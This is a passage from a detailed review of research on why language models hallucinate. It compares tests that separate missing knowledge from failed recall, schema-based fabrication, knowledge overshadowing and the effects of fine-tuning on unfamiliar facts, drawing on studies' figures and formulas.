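Combining ten paraphrases, three instructions and five settings gives 150 attempts. These are far from independent, since a model tends to repeat its answers, so the last column exaggerates the problem. But passing by guessing is still a real risk for any question with few plausible answers. A model with no record of Ferrante might guess Cleveland one time in ten, because many Italian immigrants settled there, and would then probably pass the test.

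Kim and colleagues report that, for the median illusion, Gemma answered correctly on about five of the 30 paraphrases (17%) and Llama on about four (13%). A model guessing at random among six to eight plausible answers would do about as well. These results are consistent with guessing, but a weakly stored fact could also produce them.

The researchers checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the correct answer. On average, that answer was about as probable after a paraphrase as after the original question, for both illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence that the paraphrases gave no hints, but some correct answers could still have been lucky guesses.

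Guessing also means that the confabulation rate may not be an upper bound on errors from missing knowledge. If a model lacks a fact but guesses it correctly once, its wrong answers about that fact count as illusions instead of confabulations, so the rate may be too low. It could also be too high, because errors count as confabulations when the model has stored a fact that no prompt brings out, as Gekhman and colleagues' probe seemed to detect.

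Comparing the model's answers about Ferrante with its answers to similar questions would help show whether it has stored anything about him. Suppose it answers "Cleveland" under five of 30 wordings of the question about Ferrante. Those five answers are fairly strong evidence that it has if it hardly ever names Cleveland for other engineers with Italian surnames, but they are no evidence if it names Cleveland just as often for them.

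### Breaking facts that a model reliably recalls

Another approach is to start from facts that a model clearly knows and study what makes it get them wrong. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B about the same fact with different prompts and looked for cases in which it gave both correct and incorrect replies. This is a loose standard for knowing, much like the one in the re-elicitation test. For example, the model completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise with "mathematics", but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Only about half of the roughly 200 errors they examined named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text.

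Jiang and colleagues also examined how the model's answer developed from layer to layer. The correct answer ranked first at an intermediate layer in about 78% of cases where the final output was correct, compared with 31% where it was wrong. It seems that in most of these errors the model never retrieved the fact, though in some it did and later layers suppressed it.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test, counting a fact as known only if the model answered correctly in at least four of five samples. It then induced errors by showing the model three examples with false answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. A model that answers wrongly after this may just be continuing the pattern. Later that year, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig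 and colleagues, 2024) found that false examples made models miss 11 to 24% of the facts they knew, while gentler prompts made them miss 4 to 14%.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) present the fullest version of this work in *HACK*. They asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with three worked examples before each question. Each model answered each question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and unknown if none were, and set aside the 3 to 5% of questions in between.

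They then put new text before the questions the model had always answered correctly. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some imitated characters such as a nervous student or a bartender, and one told a story, with deliberate typos, about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. A "realistic" group included "Could you help me with some tricky question?" The last column below gives the percentage of known facts each model missed with the realistic prompts.

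| | Always correct | Never correct | Known facts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 29.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66.0% | 30.6% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 64.6% | 31.8% | 4.9% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 34.5% | 60.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 30.8% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 31.1% | 64.2% | 9.2% |

Even instructions to be accurate caused errors. When told to give fully correct information, Gemma changed its term for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". After a similar instruction, Mistral switched its answer on the Java Trench's location from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

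These errors are a small part of the total. Llama always answered 15,829 of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and an error rate of 5.2% on those makes about 825 errors. It never answered another 7,356 questions correctly. If it kept failing those, about a tenth of its errors would concern facts it knew. The same calculation gives 4% to 10% for the other models and for Natural Questions.

Kim and colleagues, who also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, put 62% of errors in the corresponding category. The question sets differ, but the difference in the standard of proof probably matters more. If Llama has a 13% chance of answering a typical illusion correctly and its attempts are independent, it has almost no chance of being right six times in a row and about a 43% chance of being wrong all six times. *HACK* would therefore almost never count such a fact as known, and would often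 count it as missing. Most of Kim and colleagues' illusions concern facts that a model can occasionally produce, while the errors in *HACK* concern facts that it nearly always produces. Quoting either percentage as the share of errors that models make "despite knowledge" would be misleading without describing the test used.

The stricter test gives better evidence of knowledge, because a model is unlikely to guess an obscure answer six times in a row. (It could still do so where a strong pattern happens to give the correct answer, as with a typical birthplace.) However, Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that models may store facts they consistently fail to produce, and six attempts with one prompt will miss many of these. When they varied the number of attempts, the randomness, the length of the answers and the worked examples, the classifications agreed over 92% of the time on average. The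 test is therefore reliable, but it could still consistently misclassify a stored fact as missing.

### Do induced errors resemble ordinary ones?

Simhi and colleagues say the main limitation of *HACK* is that errors that arise on their own may have different triggers and properties. They have some indirect evidence that the difference isn't large. People who rated the realistic prompts found them neutral, so the errors don't depend on trickery. A simple classifier trained to detect the errors from the model's internal activity under one type of prompt did less than five percentage points worse under another, so errors induced by different prompts seem to have something in common. Neither result compares induced errors with those the model makes when nobody is trying to cause any.

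These induced errors likely differ from the errors chatbots make in ordinary use. The researchers gave the models three worked examples when testing for knowledge but only one when trying to induce errors, so some of the errors may come from the missing examples and not from the new text. Most of the models were base models, which continue text, and their answers were at most five tokens long. By design, every induced error also concerns a fact that the model otherwise recalls reliably, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer to an ordinary question often concerns a fact that the model recalls only occasionally or not at all.

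Different prompts also caused errors on different facts. When the same model was given two types of prompt, only 29 to 47% of the errors that occurred with at least one type occurred with both. The overlap between different models was even lower, at 9 to 16%, although this comparison covered only facts that both models knew. If each model missed a random 5 to 10% of these facts, we would expect an overlap of about 3 to 5%, so some facts do seem to be more prone to errors than others. But most of the errors occurred in only one of the models compared. This is hard to explain by general patterns in language, because models trained on similar text should have learned similar patterns.

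The safest conclusion is that harmless changes to a prompt can disrupt recall of even well-learned facts. WikiProfile gives better evidence that models also fail to recall stored facts when answering ordinary questions, since its questions had no misleading text before them.

### Which remedies work on which errors

If the two kinds of error have different causes, different remedies should correct them. The next table gives the percentage of errors that each type of remedy corrected.

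| Remedy | Tested by | Fact judged accessible | Fact judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual | Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | 9–51% | 1–3% |
| Steering | Simhi and colleagues, 2025 | 13–21% | 5–7% |
| Correction based on uncertainty | Kim and colleagues | 30% | 4% |
| Adding outside knowledge | Kim and colleagues | More than 20% | About 20% |

*Steering* changes a model's internal activity while it answers. The researchers averaged the activity that accompanied correct answers and the activity that accompanied errors, and added the difference to new cases:

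$$E'=E+\alpha(F-H)$$

Here $E$ is the activity at a chosen point in the model, $F$ is its average for correct answers, $H$ is its average for errors, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Simhi and colleagues reasoned that steering should work only if the model already has the facts, since steering supplies none. They take the gap between 13–21% and 5–7% as confirmation that their test separates known facts from missing ones.

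The uncertainty-based methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison look for signs that the model is unsure, such as disagreement between repeated answers or patterns in its internal activity, and some then revise the answer. The 30% and 4% are shares of the errors these methods flagged, not of all errors. The full comparison covered 14 published methods, some of which only detect errors. The gap between illusions and confabulations appeared in both models.

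All three remedies that add no information worked much better where the test had found signs of knowledge, so the test is a useful practical guide. If rewording a question brings out the correct answer, it makes sense to try these cheaper remedies before buying a search system.

This result is weaker evidence about causes, because the groups differed from the start in how easily the model could be moved to the correct answer. A confabulation is by definition an error that persisted through every change of wording and setting, so we should expect it to persist through other disturbances too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods used only the original question, and that the gap also appeared with methods that don't use paraphrases. This answers the objection that they tested the methods on their own definition. But whenever the correct answer is already among a model's likely outputs,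 almost any disturbance has a fair chance of producing it, whether the model has stored the fact or is choosing from a short list. For the median illusion, a single rewording produces the correct answer 13 or 17% of the time.

One result from the 2024 work supports this reading. Simhi and colleagues had induced some of the errors with an instruction to be accurate. Adding another such instruction corrected 17 to 34% of them, and other phrasings worked just as well. The model was probably so close to answering correctly that any change to the prompt could restore the right answer. The repeated request for accuracy is an unlikely explanation, because the original prompt already contained one.

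Adding outside knowledge corrected only about a fifth of the confabulations and a larger share of the illusions, although it is the one remedy that should work on missing facts. This doesn't refute the missing-knowledge explanation, because these methods add text or facts without checking that they include the fact the model lacks. Kim and colleagues suggest that including that fact is what matters. A history of American bridges won't supply Ferrante's birthplace to the chatbot if the book never mentions it.

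Methods that act on the model's internal activity without adding new facts also corrected a few confabulations. The model may have stored some of the facts it got wrong, even though no prompt had drawn them out, but Kim and colleagues leave the question open. In one of the methods, the model chooses from a list of candidate answers, so it may have improved because the correct answer was on the list.

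### Confident errors despite knowledge

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for cases in which a model gets a known fact wrong without showing uncertainty. They used the same test of knowledge as *HACK*, six correct answers out of six, and induced errors with two prompts, the story about the weak student and a child's request for help with a school project. The models got between 2% and 20% of the known facts kept for analysis wrong, and the chat versions did worse than the base versions.

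The researchers measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by *semantic entropy*, which is low when repeated answers nearly all mean the same thing. To decide what counts as certain, they chose the threshold $T^*$ that best separated errors from correct answers:

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\big(\text{errors with certainty above }t\;+\;\text{correct answers with certainty below }t\big)$$

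They used equal numbers of errors and correct answers, which made the threshold stricter than the natural mix would have. Even so, 10 to 40% of the errors were above it. *HACK* repeated the analysis with more prompts and found 9 to 43%.

These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. With the realistic prompts in *HACK*, Mistral gave wrong answers for 4.9% of the TriviaQA facts it knew. About 18% of those errors were confident when the researchers measured certainty by probability, which is roughly one confident error for every 100 known facts. On Natural Questions, the rate was closer to four per 100.

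Some answers counted as errors made despite knowledge may not be errors. Simhi and colleagues give six examples, one for each model. When asked for the measure of how many species live in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity", which the dataset lists as correct, to "species richness", the usual scientific term. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, its chat version changed its answer from June Lockhart to Molly Parker. Lockhart played the part in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake. Other answers are plainly wrong. For example, the chat version of Mistral named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of one of her own books, with a probability of 0.99.

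The researchers' strict filters for synonyms and near matches removed 10 to 45% of the apparent errors, but they can't catch a different answer that is also true. Questions with two good answers are especially likely to be in the confident group, because a model has good reason to be confident in either answer. The true rate is therefore probably lower than 10 to 40%, though it's hard to guess by how much.

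Simhi and colleagues argue that confident errors are not mere noise, because the same ones recur under both prompts. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for equally large random selections of errors. But most of that difference comes from sorting the errors by certainty, rather than from choosing the most certain ones, because the least certain errors also overlapped by 23%. The evidence is stronger for the chat version of Mistral, where the most certain errors overlapped by 36% and the least certain by 14%.

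The chat models were also more confident in their errors than the base models. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version, so a larger model didn't solve the problem, at least within this range.

Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain miss errors it is certain about. In *HACK*, such methods did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, and prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Classifiers that use the model's internal activity did better on these. Simhi and colleagues improved them a further 1 to 5% by raising the share of confident errors in the training examples to 65%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that internal signals were the best uncertainty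 signals for detecting confabulations. A model's internal activity can therefore contain some sign that a confident answer is wrong, even when the answer's wording and its consistency across repeated attempts give a reader no reason to doubt it.

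## Where does the content of a fabricated answer come from?

Even if a model has no record of where Ferrante was born, something must make "Naples" a more probable answer than "Leeds" or "Lagos". The schema explanation is that the model learned from its training text where people with Italian surnames usually come from. Researchers can test this by building a similar pattern into training text, changing its strength, and checking whether the false answers change with it.

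### A formula for mixing facts and patterns

The formula below is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that language models calculate anything like it:

$$P(a)=w\,I(a)+(1-w)\,C(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$. $I(a)$ is the probability based only on the model's record of the individual, and $C(a)$ is the probability based only on what is typical of the category. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the individual record.

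Suppose 30% of the people called Ferrante in the training text came from Naples and 2% from Cleveland. Now take three Ferrantes born in Cleveland: a famous senator, a minor architect and the engineer. The model has a strong record of the senator, a weak one of the architect and none of the engineer. Both records give Cleveland a probability of 95% and Naples 1%.

| | $w$ | Probability of "Cleveland" | Probability of "Naples" |
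|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 ≈ 0.04 |
| Architect | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.21 | 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.30 ≈ 0.24 |
| Engineer | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The model answers correctly for the senator. It answers "Naples" for the engineer because the surname is its only clue, which fits the missing-knowledge explanation. For the architect, it has stored the correct city but still assigns "Naples" a slightly higher probability, which only the reconstruction explanation accounts for.

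With these numbers, "Cleveland" overtakes "Naples" once $w$ is above 0.23. If only 5% of Ferrantes came from Naples, a weight of 0.03 would be enough. A strong pattern can therefore displace a fact that a weak pattern would not. Some surnames are only weak evidence of where a person comes from. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

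### Guessing from a name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes this kind of guessing in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. When asked for the native languages of French-speaking actors, BERT answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. The answer about Marais was correct, but BERT could have produced it from the name "Jean" alone.

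Poerner and colleagues tested how much of BERT's apparent knowledge was guesswork by removing the easy questions from a standard test. They first removed questions where the name contained the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in. If the correct answer was among its top three guesses, they removed the question about that person, and the score fell to 20.2%. A version of BERT that received a code for each person or thing in place of its name scored 29.1% on the full test and 28.2% on the reduced one, so the remaining questions weren't simply harder.

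The last drop for BERT, about two points, looks small because it is an average over dozens of question types, and the filter for personal names applied to only seven of them. The filter removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

Newer models can apparently do this with names they have rarely or never seen. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares language models with a standard method that infers people's race or ethnicity from their surname and where they live. The models were much more accurate for surnames missing from the method's census list. However, the comparison favors the models because the standard method can use only location for those surnames. The missing surnames could also have been in the models' training text.

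A model can base a fabricated answer on the name in the question. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about invented people, so that the models could not be recalling stored facts. They kept the answers that appeared among a model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. One such answer gave South Korea as the country of citizenship of a person called Kye Ji-Su. The wording of a question can also supply an answer. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London so often follows "was born in" in the training text, whoever the person is.

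The researchers also found signs that models produce these answers differently from recalled facts. GPT-2 XL's middle layers were decisive at the last token of the name when it recalled a fact, but no single position was decisive when it relied on a pattern. A simple classifier using such measurements distinguished recalled facts, pattern-based answers, unsure guesses and ordinary text with 72 to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But the recalled facts were about well-known subjects and the pattern-based answers were about invented ones, so the classifier may have partly detected how well known the subject was.

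A correct answer can come from the same process. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and that earlier studies had treated as recalled. The model could plausibly have guessed 510 of them from cues in the name or the question.

### Changing the strength of the pattern

Wang and colleagues' surname experiment is the best test of whether patterns supply the content, because the researchers chose the pattern in advance. They set its strength with ρ, the probability that a surname determined an attribute such as birth city. Some of the other people received the value assigned to their surname by chance, so with $k$ possible values, the share of people who have it is

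$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With 100 possible cities, for example, this is 1% when ρ is 0, 50.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9.

As ρ rose, answers about people missing from the training data followed the surname more closely. This happened both in small models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that Wang and colleagues trained further on the profiles. The pattern therefore determined what the models fabricated, and nobody had to judge afterwards which answers were typical.

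The researchers also tested several ways of detecting fabrications. Some measured the model's uncertainty about its answer, and others looked for signs in its internal activity. Each method had to separate answers about people who were in the training data from answers about people who were not, some of whom the researchers had created by changing a known person's middle name. Several methods worked well when ρ was 0 but got sharply worse as ρ approached 0.9.

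Measures of confidence failed because a model can be nearly as confident about a stranger as about someone it knows. If a surname predicts the birth city nine times in ten, a model that has learned this should be about 90% confident about a stranger's birth city. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified learning system. When a pattern holds for 99% of examples, a system that generalises well becomes almost fully confident about new cases too. A system that memorises each example separately can easily tell that someone is a stranger, but it can't predict anything about them.

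However, the model's high confidence may be justified. If the strangers came from the same population as the people in the training data, about 90% of the surname-based answers would be correct. The test counts them all as hallucinations because the training data never gave those people's birth cities. It therefore shows that confidence no longer indicates whether the model has stored a fact, but not that it no longer predicts whether an answer is true.

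The same team's tests on real questions avoid this problem. They ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on SimpleQA and tested methods for detecting answers that were actually wrong. Every method did worse when there was more overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the things in the question and those that mention the things in the answer. In the group with the most overlap, most methods were barely better than chance.

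Strong surname patterns also made models less accurate about people whose birth cities they had learned. Almost none of the extra failures were false answers. The models had been fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers, and they began giving that reply about known people too. The pattern made it harder for the models to distinguish known people from strangers, but unlike in the architect's case, it did not replace stored facts with typical ones. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with a tenth as many.

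Wang and colleagues offer one possible case of displacement from SimpleQA. A model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers believe that the model had very likely seen the correct fact in training and that it fell back on a general link between computer scientists and the ACM. They measure the strength of such a link by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both things by the number that mention either. For "computer scientist", the result is 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy.

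Adve's own name also overlaps more with the ACM (0.0006 versus 0.0002), so the model may have learned a connection between Adve and the ACM rather than guessed from her profession. This example can't show whether a schema displaced a fact without a test of whether the model had stored her election to the Academy.

### Patterns come before facts in training

Models may rely on patterns partly because they learn them first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial biographies, typically of 64,000 people with six attributes each. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on new sentences about the same people.

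Very early in training, the models learned how common each value was. They could then predict attributes as well as an ideal system that knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual. Progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people to learn about. The models began to learn where each person was born only after this stall.

At first, the models paid little attention to a person's name. During the stall, they developed a way to carry information from the name to the point where they had to predict an attribute. Giving a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one made the stall disappear, which confirmed that the lack of this mechanism had been the obstacle. For a time, therefore, a model has learned what is typical but almost nothing about individuals.

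Zucchet and colleagues found that such a model doesn't return to those frequencies when it is later given the name of an unfamiliar person, whereas the formula does when $w$ is zero. In their data, names were unrelated to attributes, so the best prediction for an unfamiliar person was to spread the probability according to how common each value was. But as soon as the models began to learn individual facts, they became overconfident about unfamiliar people and predicted their attributes worse than the frequencies alone would.

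A prediction can be worse than one made with no knowledge. Suppose there are 100 equally common universities. A prediction's *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of $\ln 100\approx4.6$. Putting half of it on one university for no good reason, and spreading the rest evenly, gives an average loss of about 5.2.

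These models must have been drawing on something other than overall frequencies. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that particular people in the training data may influence predictions about strangers, perhaps because the model represents their names in similar ways, but they did not test this. If so, "Naples" might come from one other Ferrante born there rather than from a general pattern among Italian surnames, though the answer would look just as typical. The models were overconfident about strangers but still less confident than about people they had learned, so their confidence still gave some warning.

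### Categories borrowed from the context

The material for a wrong answer can also come from unrelated text in the prompt. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had models complete a statement about the original language of the film *A Secret*. Llama 3 8B correctly gave French, but it gave Japanese when the statement was preceded by a sentence about Honda making the Honda Civic, although neither sentence mentioned Japan. The researchers suggest that the model combined the type of answer the question called for, a language, with a feature of the added sentence, Honda's home country.

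Researchers combined about 27,600 statements with 3,900 unrelated sentences. The added text reduced Llama's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. Many of the changes seem to have replaced one wrong answer with another, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues also examined 500 answers that the unrelated text had pushed into a model's top three. They judged that 71% were of the right type and had an identifiable connection to the added sentence. This figure may be too high, because people can often find a connection between an answer and a sentence when they see both together. A fairer test would also have measured how often people find connections between answers and sentences paired at random.

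The evidence from inside the model is stronger. In Llama's intermediate layers, the word "languages" became probable before any particular language did, which fits the idea that the model selects a type of answer first. In 1,000 cases where the unrelated sentence had determined the answer, the researchers then blocked its influence at two of the model's layers. The model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 of them. Blocking lowered the probability of the answer suggested by the unrelated sentence by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when the researchers intervened at two random layers.

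The unrelated sentence determined the top answer in about 25% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 24% for the 70B version, so model size made little difference. These were base models completing artificial pairs of sentences, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots. But through the same mechanism, a model could fill the same gap in its knowledge with different fabrications in different conversations. If a user has just been asking about trams in Milan, a model with no information about Ferrante might give Milan as his birthplace.

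### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

In all the earlier examples where a pattern clearly supplied the answer, the model had no fact to recall. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a common fact displaces a rarer one that was also in the training data. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*. In their opening example, a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea and the model names Kim Jong Un. His link to North Korea is so strong that the word "singer" doesn't affect the answer.

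The researchers trained models on groups of statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers. In one version, the training data gave Dubai as the location of five events and Istanbul as the location of a sixth. An overshadowed model answers "Dubai" for the sixth event too. They measured the effect as

$$R=\frac{\text{probability of the common answer to the rarer question}}{\text{probability of the common answer to its own questions}}$$

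If a model says "Dubai" 90% of the time when the answer is Dubai and 45% of the time when the answer is Istanbul, $R$ is 0.5.

They found that $R$ rose with three quantities, each of which they varied separately:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

$P$ is how many times more often the common fact appears in training than the rarer one. $L$ is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it, so a seven-token question in which only "singer" matters has an $L$ of 7. $S$ is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of a given variable adds the same amount to $R$. Raising the popularity ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 increases $R$ as much as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1.

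Zhang and colleagues fitted these relations to models trained on meaningless strings of tokens, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They then used the relations to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by only 8% on average. Predictions this accurate would let developers estimate some errors from the training data before training a model.

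The result for size is more surprising, since larger models usually make fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at extracting common patterns and therefore more likely to apply them where they don't belong. But their largest model had only 13 billion weights, and the relation must eventually level off because a probability can't exceed one. The relation also describes competition between closely matched facts, not overall accuracy. Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma models directly recalled a greater share of the facts they had stored.

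The effect of length appears in a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about putting a *dead* cat in the box, it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat would be alive. When they described the rest of the apparatus at length, it answered 50%. The model can't have lacked the fact that the cat was dead, because the question stated it. But here, as in Hu and colleagues' example of the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, the model failed to use a word in the question, which may differ from failing to recall a birthplace.

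For the events in Dubai and Istanbul, we need to know whether the model had learned the rarer fact. If it hadn't, the error still involves a knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test storage directly, but their remedy gives indirect evidence. They run the model once on the full question $X$ and once on a version $X'$ with the distinguishing word hidden, and score each possible next token $y$ by

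$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

The score for "Kim Jong Un" falls because the name is likely even when "singer" is hidden, while the score for a real singer's name rises because the name is more likely when "singer" is visible.

With this method, Llama 2 7B went from 20.8% to 46.8% correct on the synthetic facts, and from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about when events happened. The method adds no information, so the model had probably learned something about many of the facts it had been getting wrong. It still got most of the synthetic facts wrong, though, and may never have learned those.

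Overshadowing also covers more than schemas. "Dubai" fits a schema because it is typical of events in that training set, but "Kim Jong Un" is specifically associated with North Korea and is not a typical singer.

### Stored or not, typical or not

We can sort these experiments by whether the model had stored the fact and whether the wrong answer was typical for its category.

| | Typical answer | Not typical, or no answer is typical |
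|---|---|---|
| **Fact not stored** | Wang and colleagues: strangers receive the attribute assigned to their surname. Saynova and colleagues: invented people receive the citizenship their names suggest. | Zucchet and colleagues: models are overconfident about strangers whose names predict nothing. Kalai and colleagues: a model gives three different wrong dates for one birthday. |
| **Fact stored, or probably stored** | Zhang and colleagues: "Dubai" displaces "Istanbul", in cases where their method recovers the correct answer. | Cheng and colleagues: a French film becomes Japanese after a mention of Honda. Gekhman and colleagues: a model attributes the Volvo B58 bus to BMW. |

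Daniel Ceccaldi's supposed Italian and Sarita Adve's election belong in the left-hand column, but nobody tested whether those models had stored the correct facts.

The evidence is best for errors in which the model lacks a fact and fills the gap from a schema, where researchers controlled both the facts and the pattern. It supports the two explanations equally, since these errors involve both. The strong reconstruction view depends on schema-driven errors about facts the model had stored, where the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from artificial facts. A schema doesn't explain some other fabrications, whether or not the model had stored the fact. Some other errors copy answers from a model's fine-tuning examples.

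### What would count against the schema explanation?

Almost any plausible error can look typical once we know what it is. If the chatbot had given Ferrante's birthplace as Rome, Milan or Palermo, we could have attributed the error to his surname just as easily. When Poerner and colleagues asked BERT for the native language of the French actress Orane Demazis, it predicted Albanian, and with some effort we could probably find a reason for that in her name too.

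One problem is that "typical" can mean very little. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) separates errors that share the vocabulary and form of a correct answer from inventions that don't, such as a non-existent institution. One example of the first kind is giving Sydney as the capital of Australia. By that standard, nearly every wrong birthplace is typical, because it is a city. A schema would then explain why the model named a city, but not why it named Naples.

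"Sydney" also has several possible sources. One is the schema that a country's capital is often its largest city. Another is Sydney's strong association with Australia in particular. The training text may also contain people making the same mistake. We can't tell from the error alone which of these produced it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what is typical before they ask for the fact. Poerner and colleagues did so when they asked BERT which languages a name was common in, and they could then have checked how often its errors matched those answers. Deciding first gives the schema explanation predictions that can fail.

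Suppose we ask a model where 200 little-known engineers were born. All were born in the United States, half with Italian surnames and half with Irish ones. If the model names an Italian city for 30 of the first group and two of the second, the surnames affect its answers, and changing only the surname in a question should also change the answer. If it names an Italian city for ten in each group, the surnames don't matter, even though "Naples" may seem a natural answer for someone called Ferrante.

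If schema-driven reconstruction distorts stored facts, models should make more mistakes about atypical facts than about typical ones that appear equally often in the training text. Suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of several engineers with Italian names, some born in Naples and others in Cleveland. If it recalls the Cleveland birthplaces as reliably as the Naples ones, patterns are not displacing what it has stored. Researchers would first have to establish that the model had stored both kinds of fact, because otherwise a correct answer could be a guess.

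Finally, researchers could test whether a wrong answer comes from a general pattern or from one similar person's biography. They could remove the biography of one Ferrante born in Naples from an artificial dataset and retrain the model. The model should then be much less likely to answer "Naples" for the engineer if that answer came from the one biography, but about as likely as before if it came from a pattern learned from hundreds of people.

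## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts make a model fabricate more?

When developers fine-tune a model to answer questions, some of their sample answers contain *unfamiliar facts*, which the model did not learn in pre-training and could not produce before fine-tuning. For example, a sample might give Ferrante's birthplace as Cleveland. The person who wrote it could look that up, but the model has no record of it, so the training rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for. Several researchers suspected that such examples teach models to fabricate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the first careful test of this idea.

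### Four categories of fact

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, the middle-sized version of a Google model, and questions built from Wikidata, an online database of facts. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they collected one answer generated by always taking the most likely token and 16 generated with some randomness. They then sorted each fact according to its 170 answers.

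| Category | Most likely answers | Random answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
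| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Some facts may be in the WeaklyKnown category only because the model made a lucky guess among its 160 random answers. The Unknown category looks more reliable, because the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly no matter how the researchers later fine-tuned it. Some Unknown facts could still be "lost keys" that the model had stored but could not retrieve.

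### What happened as the model learned unfamiliar facts

The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share that were Unknown but keeping the same mix of 12 question types, such as birthplaces and spouses. The model went through each set 50 times, by which point it had learned every example. After each pass, they tested it on questions about other people and things.

The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. Accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the familiar facts but only a small fraction of the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy fell as it learned the rest.

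A set with more Unknown examples also has fewer known ones, which might itself lower accuracy. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from each set and trained on the rest. When they stopped training at peak accuracy, removing these examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. So the unfamiliar facts did little harm until the model learned them.

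The relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

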